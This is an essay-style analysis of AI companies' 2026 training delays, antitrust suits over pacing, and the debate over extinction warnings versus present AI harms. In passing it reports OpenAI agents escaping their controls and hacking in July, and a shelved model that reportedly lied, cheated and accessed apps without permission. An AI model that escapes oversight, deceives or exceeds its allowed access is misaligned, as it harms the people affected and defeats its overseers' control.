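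On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, citing the July letter and the exchange of 12 September. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Huamani, Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

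The plaintiffs treated the statements as a binding deal, while Sacks suspected they were empty words. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to stay vague. A rival would learn far more from "We will delay our next training run by three months if you delay yours" than from "we need to pace the frontier", but the specific offer would also look far more like an illegal agreement.

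### What the companies gave up

OpenAI had started to show restraint at its own expense before Amodei's essay appeared. In late July it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

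OpenAI paused training a second time on 25 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company would not resume training its most advanced models until it had fixed a gap in its controls and tested them further. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The release had been due in October.

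*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) disclosed Anthropic's main sacrifice on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its work on alignment, which means making AI behave as intended. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Embedded evaluators had already begun work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

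Neither company stopped releasing models. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched three in September. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model, within weeks of when that model had been due out.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed Anthropic's steps but thought they fell short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. His model predicted that the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, postponing the full automation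 of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He would rather see a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a slowdown.

Amodei measures the time Anthropic loses to its rivals, while Lifland measures the time the world gains before AI becomes dangerous. A delay could set a company back enough to prove that it is sincere and still add very little safety. But if Anthropic's research continues almost unaffected, the company probably also loses less than six weeks to its rivals, which makes the delay weaker evidence of its sincerity.

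Some kinds of restraint may even leave a company no worse off. Amodei writes that when recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in it. If having on-site evaluators helps a company hire, a company that planned to race might invite them too. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

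### Whether the statements caused the restraint

The July letter can't explain OpenAI's first pause, which followed a security incident that OpenAI discovered on 20 July. Altman had already said that the company had partly halted by the time Mowshowitz wrote about the letter, the day after it came out. In August, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's existing safety framework required the slowdown.

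OpenAI's September pause came 13 days after Amodei's essay, but only five days after another security incident, which OpenAI gave as the reason. Knowing that its rivals also favoured a slower pace may have made stopping less frightening, but OpenAI would probably have stopped anyway.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the statements. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. But in his September essay, he wrote that the July incident at OpenAI and AI's growing ability to speed up its own development had convinced him to slow down. He urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it. So an incident may have influenced Anthropic too, even though it happened at a rival.

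Common knowledge would still play a role in that case, but it would be common knowledge of the danger rather than of other people's concern, since the incident at OpenAI was public. The explanation could also be political. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, with congressional elections less than two months away.

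It is also unclear whether anyone was coordinating. Amodei described Anthropic's steps as unilateral, and a company that would have delayed regardless of what its rivals did isn't taking part in a joint slowdown. Its rivals also couldn't respond to a delay they didn't know about. On the day Amodei disclosed the delay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but a company gives up much less by proposing standards than by matching a six-week delay.

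A better test would be a delay that a company announced in advance, without having had an incident of its own, and that embedded evaluators confirmed. The evaluators matter because, as Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden capabilities suggests, companies can't match restraint they can't see. If Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI then held back training runs of similar size, and resumed when the first company did, coordination would be the natural explanation. If each slowed down only after its own incidents, or only while Congress was considering a bill, the statements would look much less important.

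Internal records would also help, especially any showing that executives approved a delay because they expected others to follow. The antitrust suit could uncover such records if it reaches discovery. Any evidence that the statements had worked would also support the plaintiffs' case.

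## The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics dismiss the CAIS statement as cheap talk and doubt that it changed much. Others accept that a warning from famous scientists and executives can focus public attention, but object that this one focused it on the wrong thing. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes the process much as supporters of the common-knowledge argument might, with people taking cues from each other about what deserves attention and so focusing on the same thing.

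In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender listed harms they thought deserved attention, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Richards and colleagues add disinformation, military misuse and job losses. When the statement on extinction risk came out, Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* quoted the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who asked why a problem had to threaten extinction to matter. She preferred "let's just help the next person" to a story about saving the world.

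The critics make three claims that need separate evidence. They say that attention and money are limited, that talk of extinction advertises the power of AI products, and that such talk helps AI companies shape the rules in their own favour.

### Limited attention and money

Richards and colleagues object to making extinction a global priority because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They would still let some research on extinction continue. Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in Undark that the statement implies a trade-off by using the word "priority."

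How much the trade-off matters depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues think it very unlikely, because AI relies on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and people could intervene many times before an automated economy replaced them. Hanna and Bender call the danger a fantasy and compare language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", toys that give random answers. That comparison is harder to defend now that OpenAI has slowed its Astra model, in August 2026, because of concern about hacking.

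The philosopher Huw Price answered a similar editorial in the journal Nature. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs everything else, however small its probability. But eight billion lives is a finite stake, and Price points out that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

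Even so, a regulator deciding how to spend an hour also needs to know how much that hour would reduce each risk. Richards and colleagues have a point when they say that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators little to act on.

Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising extinction may hinder work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". This is hard to reconcile with limited attention, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is an hour not spent on extinction. The claim holds only if reducing present harms also makes extinction less likely. They believe it does, but in that case some work on extinction should also reduce present harms.

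Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the CAIS statement and collect signatures as volunteers, answer this objection in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They trace present and future harms to shared causes, including the difficulty of making AI behave as intended and competition between companies with little accountability. In one of their examples, a health system meant to allocate care by need discriminated against Black patients because its designers had used past spending as a measure of need. They recommend public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social impacts.

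An audit could look for both racial bias and signs that a model evades human control, so this reply is convincing for harms that nobody intended. It is weaker for surveillance or wage theft, where the software may do what its buyer wants. Accountability would help in those cases, but research on making AI follow its operator's intentions might not. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

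### Evidence that concern moves from one harm to another

If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should worry less about other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

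Headlines about extinction raised concern about it, increasing ratings of how capable AI is of causing extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

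| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's figures imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop that large unlikely. Participants in all the groups also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

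This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which a reader who learns about one danger stops worrying about another. But participants saw the headlines only once, and in these ratings they could mark every danger as serious. A legislature with one free week for hearings has to choose which dangers to spend it on.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. The argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, turns discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future, and that these effects together distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find the causal claims weakest.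 They also reject the assumption that attention to one harm must come at the expense of another, though they accept that some distraction is possible. They aren't neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Part of their evidence comes from a 2023 analysis that looked for signs of distraction in five places:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although concern about extinction had surged that spring.
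- **Google searches.** In a simple statistical model, more interest in extinction went with slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics, and with more interest in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The other ten topics showed no clear effect.
- **Social media.** Prominent critics concerned with present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
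- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. Its 2021 grant had come to about $114,000 a year. Hanna's own institute also received a larger annual sum than before.
- **Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change may have drawn attention from air pollution, but the evidence was unclear.

The analyst thought each kind of evidence was weak on its own, but that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim. The search results are especially weak evidence, because the release of new AI models could have increased interest in every topic at once. The analyst also came to doubt that the question mattered, since people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little reason to argue about distraction. That is mostly right, but two people who both put the chance of extinction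 at 5% could still disagree about what a regulator should do first.

Neither the experiments nor the 2023 analysis measured how legislators divide their time, but laws are a rough guide. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. That autumn, Newsom signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed another requiring safeguards for companion chatbots.

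Legislators can evidently deal with both kinds of harm in the same year. But we can't tell from these laws which other bills legislators would have passed if nobody had warned of extinction, or how many hours of hearings each subject took. The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments could handle present harms better than the summit could.

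### Fear as advertising

Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, so the warning can also promote the product. Bender told Vice that the statement looked like "a media stunt" that made the technology seem more effective than it was. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote, because businesses and governments that hear how powerful AI is will fear being left behind. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

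Brauner and Chan reply that most signers of the CAIS statement were academics who didn't work for industry. This counts against the idea that the statement was an industry ploy, but companies could still benefit from someone else's sincere warning. Calo himself thinks most signers are genuinely worried.

There is little evidence that the warnings brought in money. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute both the money and the alarm to the success of ChatGPT. Warnings can also put customers off. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, cited this as a reason to stop using generative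 AI, while acknowledging that some of the industry's talk might be marketing.

### Rules that suit the companies

The charge of self-interest is stronger when it concerns regulation. A week before the CAIS statement appeared, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its planned AI law, which would have required companies to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. Critics would predict that someone acting from self-interest would welcome concern about a distant danger while resisting an immediate duty. Calo expected that action against extinction would require little more from companies than vague papers, workshops and donations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training delays in 2026 went further, even if the companies gave up less than they suggest.

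Swoboda and colleagues argue that deliberately frightening politicians would be a risky strategy for a company, because it would probably lead to more regulation. But regulation can help an established company if it hurts rivals more. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) makes a detailed version of this argument in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, a response to Amodei's September call to slow down. He points out that customers can switch chatbots very easily, so each company must keep paying for newer models to keep them. A truce would end this expense, but antitrust law forbids one, and a truce would leave the market open to Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Doctorow argues that if governments accepted that superintelligence threatens humanity, they could permit the truce and ban the Chinese models.

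In the two-company game, this gives both companies a reason to prefer pacing together even if neither fears a disaster. Their public support for pacing would then be poor evidence that they think AI is dangerous. They might find it easier to coordinate, but their customers would be worse off.

Doctorow supports his suspicions with cases in which technology companies avoided competing, including secret agreements not to hire each other's engineers. These cases show that such companies are willing to collude, but not that the danger is invented. The antitrust waiver that Amodei requested was also narrower than the truce Doctorow describes.

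Investors also make this complaint, not only opponents of the industry. In Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), an interview from two days before the July employees' letter, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz defended openly available models as critical for security, innovation and competition. The interview also covered what might happen if a few leading companies came to dominate AI. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), the investor Joe Lonsdale warned that safety rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. His warning is more persuasive because he has a stake in Anthropic and might profit from an oligopoly.

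In August, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's answer to the general charge. He wrote that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies, including itself. Each proposal should therefore be judged separately. For example, placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies would burden those companies most, while a ban on open models would mainly burden their rivals.

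Richards and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that limits on open models make sense to someone who fears that AI will escape human control, but could also obstruct efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. On this issue, preventing loss of control competes with addressing present harms, and giving both more attention wouldn't remove the conflict.

### How critics responded in 2026

By 2026, some critics objected more to the people giving the warnings than to the subject of the warnings. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) came out two days after Amodei's September essay. The group campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, and its director, Evan Greer, called for laws that hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and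 affected communities, and to avoid undermining open models or entrenching the largest companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom. But he noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank regulators, who can call on government penalties. The July letter met similar complaints. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) mentions regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China and the industry's failure to stop on its own, but not distraction from present harms. Doctorow still held that older objection, and called alarm about superintelligence "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's boasts and adds that they are bad.

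The July hacking by OpenAI's agents made it harder to separate present harms from future ones, because a failure of control now had real victims. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026) attributes the hacking to a badly trained model rather than one that was too clever. The incident partly supports Richards and colleagues, who had predicted that flawed AI was more likely than superintelligence to cause disasters. It also supports Brauner and Chan, who had said that the difficulty of making AI behave as intended is a cause of both present harms and extinction risk.

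The overlap is largest for cybersecurity, where better control of AI agents would protect companies now and might prevent worse harm later. It is much smaller for most of the harms on Hanna and Bender's list. Keeping agents inside a test environment does not help a tenant whom screening software wrongly rejects or a worker whose employer uses software to underpay them.
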